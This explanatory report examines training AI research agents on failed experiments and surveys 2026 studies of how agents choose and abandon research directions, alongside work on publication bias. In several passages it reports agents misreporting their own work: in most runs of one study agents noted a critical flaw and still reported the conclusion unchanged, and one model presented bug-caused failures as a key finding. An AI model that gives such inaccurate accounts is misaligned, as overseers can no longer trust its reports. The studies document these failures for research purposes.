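# Training research agents on failed explorations as well as successes

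## What does training on failed explorations mean?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human help. It combines a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, with tools for editing code, launching jobs and reading results. The model learns about research mostly from accounts of what worked, in published papers and in records of earlier agent runs from which developers removed the unsuccessful ones. Training on failed explorations means also including unsuccessful attempts in some form, in the hope that the agent gets better at telling a promising direction from a poor one.

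"Training on failed explorations" can refer to several quite different procedures, and the "failure" can be anything from a bug in a script to a careful experiment that found no effect.

### The loop a research agent runs

Most research agents repeat a short cycle in which they propose a change, implement it, measure the result and decide what to do with it. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single language model spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network this way. On each pass, the agent read its research log, proposed a change to one variable with a written reason, edited the code, logged the planned change and submitted one experiment to a computing cluster. It then compared the main metric with that of the best design so far. If the metric improved, the new design became the baseline. Otherwise,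 the agent removed the change from the code but kept its entry in the log.

Fortune (2026) describes a simpler version, the "Karpathy Loop", named after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His autoresearch project gave an agent one file to modify, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same cycle, with a commit after every improvement and a rollback after every setback. This kind of rule determines whether to keep the changes from a finished experiment, but not which experiment to run next or when to give up on a line of work. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) treats those decisions as harder because the metric alone does not determine them.

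Research judgment is the ability to tell, before running an experiment, which direction is worth pursuing and when to stop. Researchers often call it research taste, but they use the term in different ways. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) uses it to mean judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses it descriptively, for how closely a model anticipates the choices a research community goes on to make, and warns that a close match does not by itself imply better research. An agent with a limited budget needs taste in Kanke's sense, because it has to pick experiments that are worth running, whether or not other researchers would have picked them.

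An experiment that will probably fail can still be worth running if the failure would rule out a line of work that takes a lot of resources. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected improvement in later decisions from an experiment's result, minus the resources the experiment uses. This value is close to zero when the result is predictable in advance, however good the result is.

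### One project, three directions

In an invented project, an agent has to lower the error rate of a small model that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. With the starting recipe, the model gets 12.0% of the test photographs wrong, and a training run takes an hour.

The agent first tries weight averaging, which averages the model's internal numbers over the last several saved copies instead of using the final copy alone. The error jumps to 31%, so the agent reverts the change and moves on. The error jumped because the script mistakenly included the untrained starting copy in the average, so the agent never properly tested weight averaging.

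The agent next tries label smoothing, which trains the model toward slightly less than full certainty. It implements the technique correctly and trains five times from different random starting points. The average error is 12.1%, compared with 12.0% for five runs of the old recipe. Runs of the same recipe differ by about 0.3 points, so this sound test found no measurable difference.

Then the agent feeds the model larger images in the last part of training. The error falls to 10.4%, repeat runs give similar results, and the agent commits the change. It had also considered starting from a much bigger model that others had already trained on millions of photographs, but rejected this in one line because the graphics card had too little memory.

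How much of this a later model could learn from depends on the kind of document that reaches it:

| | Published paper | Success-filtered dataset | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging (bug) | Nothing | Nothing | The faulty script, the 31% result, the decision to revert |
| Label smoothing (sound test, no effect) | Nothing, or a line in an appendix | Nothing | The reason for trying it, all the runs, the decision to stop |
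| Larger images (worked) | The method, the result and a rationale written afterwards | The steps that led to the gain | The same steps, with the agent's expectation before the run |
| Bigger model (never run) | Nothing | Nothing | One line with the reason for passing it over, and no result |

A trace is the full ordered record of what an agent or person considered, did and observed while working on a problem. Papers leave out much of this record, and publication bias, the tendency for positive results to reach print more often than null or negative ones, makes the gap larger. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, try to recover part of what is missing from the version history of the code behind published papers. They label each research decision as retained, superseded by a later one, or abandoned without a successor.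 Version histories also have gaps, because they contain only what somebody committed. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the repository received one commit per accepted hypothesis, so training data collected from the code history without the log would include only the successes.

The middle column of the table assumes that the dataset stores each direction as a separate run. If all three directions are in one long run that ends at 10.4%, a filter that checks only the final result keeps the whole run, including the bug. Success-only data can therefore contain many mistakes. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a paper on agents that repair software, likewise observes that expert demonstrations rarely go straight to the goal. The filter removes only runs that ended badly, such as one in which the agent tried weight averaging and label smoothing and then ran out of time.

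### Kinds of failure

A failed exploration is all or part of a trace that did not reach the goal, whatever the cause. A dead end is a direction that someone explored and then abandoned, or should have abandoned. Neither definition includes the reason for the failure, which is most of what matters to anyone who wants to learn from the record.

Weight averaging failed because of faulty execution, so the 31% is evidence about the script and almost no evidence about averaging. *AI needs science's search history*, an essay in Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, similarly argues that in laboratory biology a bare "it failed" could mean an underpowered test, a degraded reagent or a wrong hypothesis, and that a model that cannot tell which will learn noise.

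Label smoothing produced an informative null result. To recognize one, a reader needs reason to believe that the experiment followed its plan and could have detected an effect. Kanke uses model auditors to judge whether each experiment was valid and faithful to its registered plan, and model reviewers to judge separately whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, counts against it, is mixed or is inconclusive. Whether the result met a threshold set in advance is a third question. If the agent had required a two-point gain from the larger images, their 1.6-point gain would have been recorded as a failure even though the evidence clearly favored them.

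Some failures are errors of timing. The agent dropped weight averaging too early, and it would have dropped label smoothing too late if it had spent the following week testing it at eleven different strengths. These errors are hard to find afterwards because a log shows that the agent abandoned a direction but seldom shows whether it should have. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the agent must write down, before each run, its hypothesis, the mechanism it expects and a numerical prediction of failure, which serves as a kill criterion. A later reader can then at least compare the decision to stop with the agent's own rule.

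The bigger model is in another category because nobody ran it, so it has no outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which results exist only for the options that somebody chose to try. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never uses cryo-electron microscopy because it does not own the microscope. A model trained on the laboratory's records would learn that the technique is rarely the right choice. Training on the leaf project's records would produce the same kind of false conclusion about big models, because of the project's small graphics card.

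### How a language model learns from a record

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most training methods change the weights to shift these probabilities, and they differ in which tokens they make more or less likely.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example texts and adjust its weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. For an agent, each example is a trace, an alternating sequence of actions and the observations that followed them, and developers routinely train the model to predict only the actions. Because this training is imitation, it makes both the good and bad actions in the examples more likely.

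Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds a filter before the same procedure. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the developers ran a model ten times on each of a set of programming tasks and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 runs whose code passed the tests. The filter protects the model from copying failed work. However, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that a large share of runs fail on hard tasks, and that discarding them also discards the good steps they contain. Of the roughly 25,000 software-repair runs they worked with, 61% had not solved their task.

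Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own failures as well as its successes. The model makes several attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest form in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, where a correct answer gets +1, a wrong one gets −1, and every token in the answer gets the same score. Other systems use a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step.

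In-context learning changes a model's output by adding examples or notes to its prompt, without changing its weights. The effect lasts only as long as that material stays in the prompt.

### Five uses of a failure

The most direct use of failed explorations is to train a model to imitate the whole trace, including the dead ends. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They wrote out complete searches as text, with wrong turns and backtracking, and trained a model to produce that text. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. They wanted the model to see examples of recovering from mistakes, which clean solutions don't contain. In the leaf project, the same method would teach a model to test an idea, see no effect and move on, but it would also teach it to write the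 faulty averaging script.

Loss masking is meant to teach the model the recovery without the error. The mistaken step stays in the text that the model reads, but training does not reward the model for producing it. *SWE-Lego* finds such steps by searching for error messages, with an exception for errors that arise when the agent deliberately reproduces a bug or runs tests. Slinko and colleagues use a second language model to judge every step in a failed run, and they mask the steps it marks as harmful. They instruct this critic to imagine the shortest correct path and compare each step with it. That standard is workable for repairing software, but in research it can lead the critic to judge by hindsight. A critic might well mark the label-smoothing test as harmful because the shortest path to 10.4% does not include it, even though running the test was a reasonable decision at the time.

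Training can also use a failure as a negative signal, making the failed action less likely. Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that the lost probability goes to the alternatives roughly in proportion to the probability they already had, so the model falls back on its existing preferences without learning what to do instead. When one score covers a whole run, a penalty can also discourage good steps. Penalizing the label-smoothing run, for example, would discourage both the choice of label smoothing and the good habit of repeating a measurement five times.

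When a model is trained to predict what will happen if someone runs a program, a failed run supplies a correct answer, so there is no need to decide whether to copy the failure or punish it. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model on logged machine-learning programs and their output. From the code, the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit, the model predicts whether the program will crash, what it will print and what score it will reach. The training data deliberately includes failed runs, because a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a warning would help an agent most. This kind of model is a research world model, and an agent can consult it before spending an hour on the real run.

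The remaining use of failed explorations is as memory that the agent reads at run time. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each finished task succeeded and distills the run into short lessons. When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves the relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's instructions. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the lessons. From the 31% result, an agent might note "weight averaging hurts" or "check which copies the script averages". The first note would lead later agents to avoid weight averaging, while the second would lead them to check how it was implemented. *RRM* (2026), a memory design for agents that search for information, allows for this by storing lessons from failures separately and applying them under stricter conditions, on the view that a success confirms the strategy behind it but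 a failure yields only a hypothesis about what went wrong.

Imitation, masking, negative signals and training to predict outcomes all change the model's weights, but memory does not. A model can also use memory to predict outcomes without changing its weights. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by putting compact experiment records in the prompt. Each record gives the setting, the change somebody tried and the measured result, good or bad. Ko and colleagues train their predictor instead.

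Another way to train on a failed run is to change its goal. *AgentHER* (2026) looks for a different goal that the run did reach, then trains on the run and that goal as a positive example. The label-smoothing run, for example, failed to lower the error rate, but it is an excellent demonstration of how to find out whether label smoothing helps this model.

### Three claims to keep apart

The case for training on failures depends on three claims, and people often argue for one but conclude another. The modest claim is that failures contain information. The label-smoothing runs clearly do, and so does the weight-averaging run if the record includes the script and not just the 31% figure.

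Whether a given training method can extract that information is a separate question. Training a model to predict the results of the same five label-smoothing runs could make it a better forecaster. Training it to imitate the runs could teach it to waste time on label smoothing, and punishing it for them could discourage careful testing.

The most important claim for research agents is that training on failed explorations improves their research judgment. A model might learn from a thousand failed runs to load the right files and repair its own crashes. Its scores would rise, but it might still be no better at choosing between label smoothing and larger images before trying either. Detecting better judgment requires examining the choices a model makes on unfamiliar projects before any results are available. Air Street Press proposes giving some models papers alone and others papers plus decision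 histories, then asking them all to rank possible next experiments on such projects. If the histories help only in the laboratory that produced them, they are a useful record for that laboratory, but the models have not learned general research judgment.

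## How well do research agents choose and abandon directions today?

In 2026 several groups measured how well agents choose research directions and when they abandon them. Some let an agent run a whole project and then read its logs. Others tested a single decision by asking a model what it would do next or what result it expected. These decisions need separate tests because agents already do very well when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic's account of its own use of AI, *When AI builds itself* (2026), describes a task of speeding up a small training program. Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But Anthropic lists recognizing a dead end among the things people still do better.

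### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a tool that detects when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

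The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and paid GPU time. They handled all the engineering, including literature reviews, debugging and hundreds of experiments. On a six-point reviewing scale, the personas paper received a 2 (reject) and the detector paper received a 1 (strong reject).

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures from the logs. The agents misjudged how good publishable work has to be, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, backtracked poorly from dead ends, managed time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions.

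Trial runs had shown that the agents settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers barred each agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a helper model, rated its exploration as sufficient. This did not solve the problem. The personas agent budgeted 42 hours for exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three planned methods gave some positive results. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It never changed course after that, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

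Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, saw little effect, and moved on to something more modest. They ended up with the least interesting idea on their list. Tests this weak can't justify abandoning a direction. If a direction has a 50% chance of working, and a test detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 42%. If the test could detect 90% of real effects, the same result would lower it to about 10%.

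The agents gave up individual hypotheses too early, but once they had settled on an overall approach, they kept it too long. Their own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started subagents with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

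Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent toward its sweeping negative conclusion. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, and the original authors had much longer and used far more computing. A rerun of the detector question with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and OpenAI's own agent software (Codex) reproduced most of the failures, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days and did find a dataset with a real-world shift.

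### Changing the plan or repairing it

A much larger set of logs comes from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model by further training. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,338 runs from the benchmark. They define an agent's strategy as its training algorithm, its source of data and its sequence of training stages. They call everything else execution, including fixing bugs, adjusting the learning rate and reformatting the data.

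The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments, or 2.1%. Their opening strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly began by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, and Codex mostly began with a method that trains far fewer of them. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, final scores stayed close to zero, but no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of pairs.

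An agent that starts with the best strategy should keep it, so rarely changing strategy is not necessarily a mistake. Lim and colleagues therefore separate the points an agent loses through poor execution from those it loses by keeping its opening strategy. If the best possible score is 80, the best score within the opening strategy is 60, and the agent reaches 55, then better execution could recover 5 points, but recovering the other 20 would require a new strategy.

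To test whether switching strategy would have helped, the researchers took runs at their midpoint and compared how the agent did on its own with how it did after a person told it to change strategy. Both versions started from the same checkpoint with the same remaining budget. The instructed version did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points, so a better direction was available and the agent could carry it out. However, the gain also reflects the judgment of the person who gave the instruction, and the comparison covers only one small base model.

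Agents can also abandon a direction that works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The best attempt by a model that had not seen the paper achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, had probably read the paper in training. It began to implement the technique, which the human researchers had already made work, but gave up after several experiments had negative results. It may have had trouble with the implementation, since at least one other model with access to the method also fell short of the original result.

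In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks across seven scientific fields, all drawn from published research. They sorted the failures in these 800 runs into 45 patterns. Engineering problems accounted for only 7.9% of the failures. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and then reported its conclusion unchanged.

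One of their cases shows how hard it is to judge a decision to quit. An agent was scored on its average over six physics subproblems. Five scores were between −2.4 and +0.9, and the sixth was −12.1. The agent correctly noted that the sixth dominated the average. Earlier work had raised that score from −56.5, but after one more attempt failed, the agent concluded that it lacked the data to go further. It then improved a subproblem on which it was already ahead, which raised the average by 0.07. Improving the worst score by about 3.5% would have raised the average as much, but nobody established whether the agent had the data to do so.

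Fei and colleagues count few failures to change the plan. Stopping early, polishing details and clinging to a failed approach together make up about 3% of all instances. This count is probably too low, because a judge reading the logs can't see an alternative that the agent never considered. A language-model agent labelled the instances, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts overall. But Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for shallow reasoning and failure to adapt, the two categories that bear most on research judgment.

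### Predicting a result before the run

The results in a project log depend on coding skill, luck and the time available as well as judgment. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, isolated one part of judgment by asking models to forecast results. For eight past machine-learning competitions, three models proposed changes to a working solution, implemented them and measured the new scores, producing 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable. Five leading models then predicted each new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea and the code that implemented it, without records of earlier experiments.

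The competitions use different metrics, so Bansal and colleagues express every change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the changes on the same task. Their main measure is R², the share of the variation in the predictions that a straight-line fit to the real outcomes explains. It is 1 if the predictions and outcomes fall exactly on a sloped line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Model | R² | Share of the best idea's gain | Slope | Right direction |
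|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 0.21 | 69% |

If an agent can run only one experiment, the expected quality of its first choice depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is the square root of R². Suppose that both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.7. An idea whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will then turn out, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above average. Likewise, the model's top-ranked idea will bring, on average, 70% of the gain of the truly best idea. In a batch of ten ideas, the best one is typically about 1.54σ better than the average idea. Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would be about 1.08σ better, and Kimi K3's about 0.55σ. These gains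 are relative to the average idea, so if most ideas in a batch do harm, the top-ranked one may do harm too.

The slope in the table compares the size of the predicted changes with the size of the real ones. All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ. An uncertain forecaster should be cautious in this way, because extreme results are partly due to things nobody could foresee. But an agent deciding whether to run an experiment has only the forecast, so it needs to know the average real change per unit of predicted change, which is R² divided by the slope. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1σ, the real gain averaged about 0.8σ, so an agent should reduce these forecasts slightly rather than inflate them.

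Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a competition with tabular data to 0.02 on leaf classification. An agent that is accurate on one kind of problem may therefore do little better than guessing on another.

The pooled figures probably overstate how well the models choose ideas. To get a wide spread of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, but a real agent chooses among ideas that are all meant to help. Telling a harmful change from a helpful one is easier than ranking several helpful ones. The models also saw the finished code, while an agent usually has to choose a direction before anyone has written the code. The three strongest models predicted less well without it.

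### Second-guessing human researchers

Anthropic compared how well models and people choose the next step in research. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

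Anthropic selected these moments because its researchers had made mistakes in them, so the percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 other moments where the person's choice was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

How well the models would do across all decisions depends on how often researchers take detours. If Mythos Preview won 20% of the comparisons at strong moments, and every decision resembled either a detour or a strong moment, detours would have to make up about 68% of decisions for the model to win half of them. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic reports the 20% for its models together rather than for Mythos Preview alone.

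Hindsight also affects the result. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, even if it was sensible at the time. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so it had no chance to fail. This is the selective labels problem again, and here it favors the models. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress because both models faced the same 129 moments, although with a sample of that size each figure is uncertain by about eight points either way.

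### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and running pilot experiments. In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

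In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Blaming weight averaging for poor results caused by a bug in the script is the same kind of error.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's tasks also include graphic design, so the overall results are weak evidence about research judgment in particular, and they reflect one organization's standards. They may also become outdated quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation group METR from the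 same month, also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Why agents stay with a failing direction

An agent might keep a failing strategy because it has lost track of what failed. Lim and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice on training, and a second agent that diagnosed the trained models on request. With this help, the agent executed better, closing 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the version that the model's developer had trained to follow instructions, up from 48.6% without it.

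The main agent hardly changed its strategy. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On a coding benchmark, the journal showed that fine-tuning had stopped helping, and the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The main agent wrote a script for it but never ran it, and tried 14 versions of fine-tuning in a row. Extra computation made little difference on the hardest benchmark, where using about 14 million more tokens solved one more problem.

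This agent had its failures recorded in its journal and still did not switch, which counts against the idea that agents only need to know about their failures. It counts less against the idea that they need to train on failures, because a model that had learned from many examples of people dropping a stalled approach might have responded differently to the same journal. Lim and colleagues call for training that explicitly rewards the decision to revise a strategy, but they did not try it.

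Other explanations fit the evidence about as well. Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models because the same failures appeared in all eight of their combinations of model and agent program. However, they paired each model with only one program, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, so their design cannot fully separate the effects of the model from those of the program. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or became locked into an early belief. Other possible causes are published papers that omit null results and instructions that required a finished paper whatever the outcome.

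A shortage of failures in the training data could explain why the same model forecasts well in one competition and hardly at all in another only if the shortage were worse for some kinds of problem. These studies show that agents often choose and abandon directions badly, but none of them varied the training data, so they don't show that a lack of failures in it is the cause.

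## What do published papers leave out, and do models inherit the gap?

Unreported failures could explain some of research agents' bad choices, but only if failures are scarce in the models' training data and that scarcity distorts the models' predictions or proposals. Researchers have measured the scarcity many times, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. There is much less evidence for the distortion.

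### Experiments that never became papers

*The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) gave the problem its usual name. Many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If scientists test a hundred ideas that are all wrong, about five of the tests will come out significant by luck. In the extreme case Rosenthal describes, journals are filled with those five, and the other 95 stay in file drawers.

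Rosenthal also showed how to calculate how many hidden null results would make a published finding no longer statistically significant. Each study has a z-score, which is its result divided by its standard error, the typical size of its random error. The combined z-score of several studies is the sum of their z-scores divided by the square root of the number of studies. Hidden studies whose z-scores average zero lower the combined score because they increase the number of studies without changing the sum. If k published studies have z-scores that add up to S, it takes S²/2.706 − k hidden studies to bring the combined score down to the edge of significance, where 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided 5% test. For ten studies with a z-score of 2 each, S is 20, and the answer is about 138.

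The success rate is far more sensitive to hidden failures. In the same example, ten of them are enough to cut it from 100% to 50%. So a reader can correctly conclude from a literature that an effect exists and still badly overestimate how often experiments of that kind work, which an agent needs to know when it sets a budget.

In most fields, nobody knows what the unpublished studies contain. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, studied an exception, a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers who apply to it. Because the program archives every study, they could trace 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and ask the researchers what had happened to the ones they couldn't find. Every proposal had passed peer review, and the program required enough statistical power, so a null result was unlikely to mean only that the sample was too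 small.

They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the authors' hypotheses, null if it supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Result | Share of all experiments | Chance of publication | Share of published experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41% | about 60% | about 52% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% | about 39% |
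| Null | 22% | about 20% | about 9% |

Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers never wrote them up. About 65% of the null experiments never became papers, compared with roughly 5% of the strong ones. Once written up, about 57% of the null results and 63% of the strong ones were published, which is not a significant difference. A developer who wanted to train on these failures therefore couldn't get many of them from journals' rejected submissions.

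Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller convenience samples, so the literature includes their positive results but not the null results from the better tests.

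### How the filter changes the success rate

Suppose researchers run 100 experiments and 20 succeed. If they publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see 18 successes and 8 failures. The apparent success rate is 18 out of 26, or 69%, when the real one is 20%.

The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

published odds = true odds × (publication rate of successes ÷ publication rate of failures)

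Here the true odds of success are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a success is nine times as likely as a failure to be published, so the odds among published papers are 2.25. With the true odds fixed, the share of published papers that report a success depends only on the ratio of the two publication rates. If researchers published just 9% of successes and 1% of failures, there would be far fewer papers, but 69% of them would still report a success.

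*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites two studies of how often published papers report positive results. Fanelli (2012) examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share with positive results stayed above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. They found positive results in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

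If the true rate of positive results in psychology were 44%, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one for 96% of published results to be positive. In Franco and colleagues' data, a strong result was only about three times as likely to be published as a null one. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different kinds of research, and psychologists may save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports. But the gap is tenfold, so unpublished failures probably don't explain all of it, and some failures seem to be published as successes.

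### Failures that reach print as successes

This has happened in machine learning too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to use neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids and related systems. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. Of the 82 papers the review found that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or varied.

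A speed comparison is fair only if the two methods are equally accurate or take equally long, and if the standard method is an efficient one for that equation. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 broke at least one of these rules. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and the standard method did better in seven. One neural network that had seemed up to 1,000 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

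Authors also left failures out of papers they did publish. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winning papers with a random sample of 60 papers about physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Relative speed or compute use appeared in 80% of the abstracts in the first group but only 8% in the second, and only 12% of the papers in the second group mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting rather than proof, but they could not think of another explanation.

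Failures reported as successes are harder to correct than missing failures. In the example with 100 experiments, suppose researchers publish 8 of the 80 failures as failures and another 8 as successes. Readers see 26 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 76%, and almost a third of the successes are false. If a developer recovered the 64 missing failures and added them to the training data, the apparent rate would fall to about 27%, close to the true rate of 20%. But the data would still contain the eight false successes, any of which could lead an agent to pursue a direction that doesn't work.

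*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines the null result gap as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when somebody repeats the study. For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 92% and the second to be 36%, the success rate of a project that repeated 100 studies, which makes the gap 56 percentage points. A repeat study can fail even when the original finding is true, so this is a rough estimate, and Chauhan treats it as one.

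### Do models expect too many successes?

Chauhan argues that AI systems inherit the gap and then widen it when they retrieve papers, summarize them and evaluate the results. Multiplying assumed effects for the three stages, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, gives a combined factor of 2.18. This figure only illustrates the argument, because the assumed effects are loosely based on studies of publication bias, AI summaries and AI judges, and nobody measured them in a working research agent. Lee similarly suggests that training mainly on positive results may leave a model poor at judging which directions are viable, and proposes experiments to test this.

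A model does not automatically inherit the gap, because some of its training text states success rates that it would otherwise have to infer by counting papers. Lee's own paper, for example, mentions that more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval.

A model that overestimates success may still choose well. If publication multiplies the apparent odds of success by the same factor for every direction, the ranking of directions stays the same, and an agent that picks the most promising one will make the same choice. But it will plan for too few failures and probably persist too long. The ranking can change when publication leaves out a larger share of failures in some directions than in others. Suppose that direction A succeeds 20% of the time and researchers publish 10% of its failures, while direction B succeeds 30% of the time and they publish 30% of its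 failures. If they publish 90% of the successes in both, A appears to succeed 69% of the time and B only 56%, so a reader would choose the worse direction.

The clearest sign of overestimation comes from social science. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 play the participants and compared its answers across the experimental conditions to predict each effect. The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. In an earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. But the predicted effects were systematically too large.

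Publication bias could produce this error. Suppose a message really shifts opinion by 2 points, and each experiment measures the shift with a standard error of 2 points. A result then has to exceed about 3.9 points to be statistically significant. If researchers publish only results above that threshold, the average published effect will be about 5 points, two and a half times the true effect.

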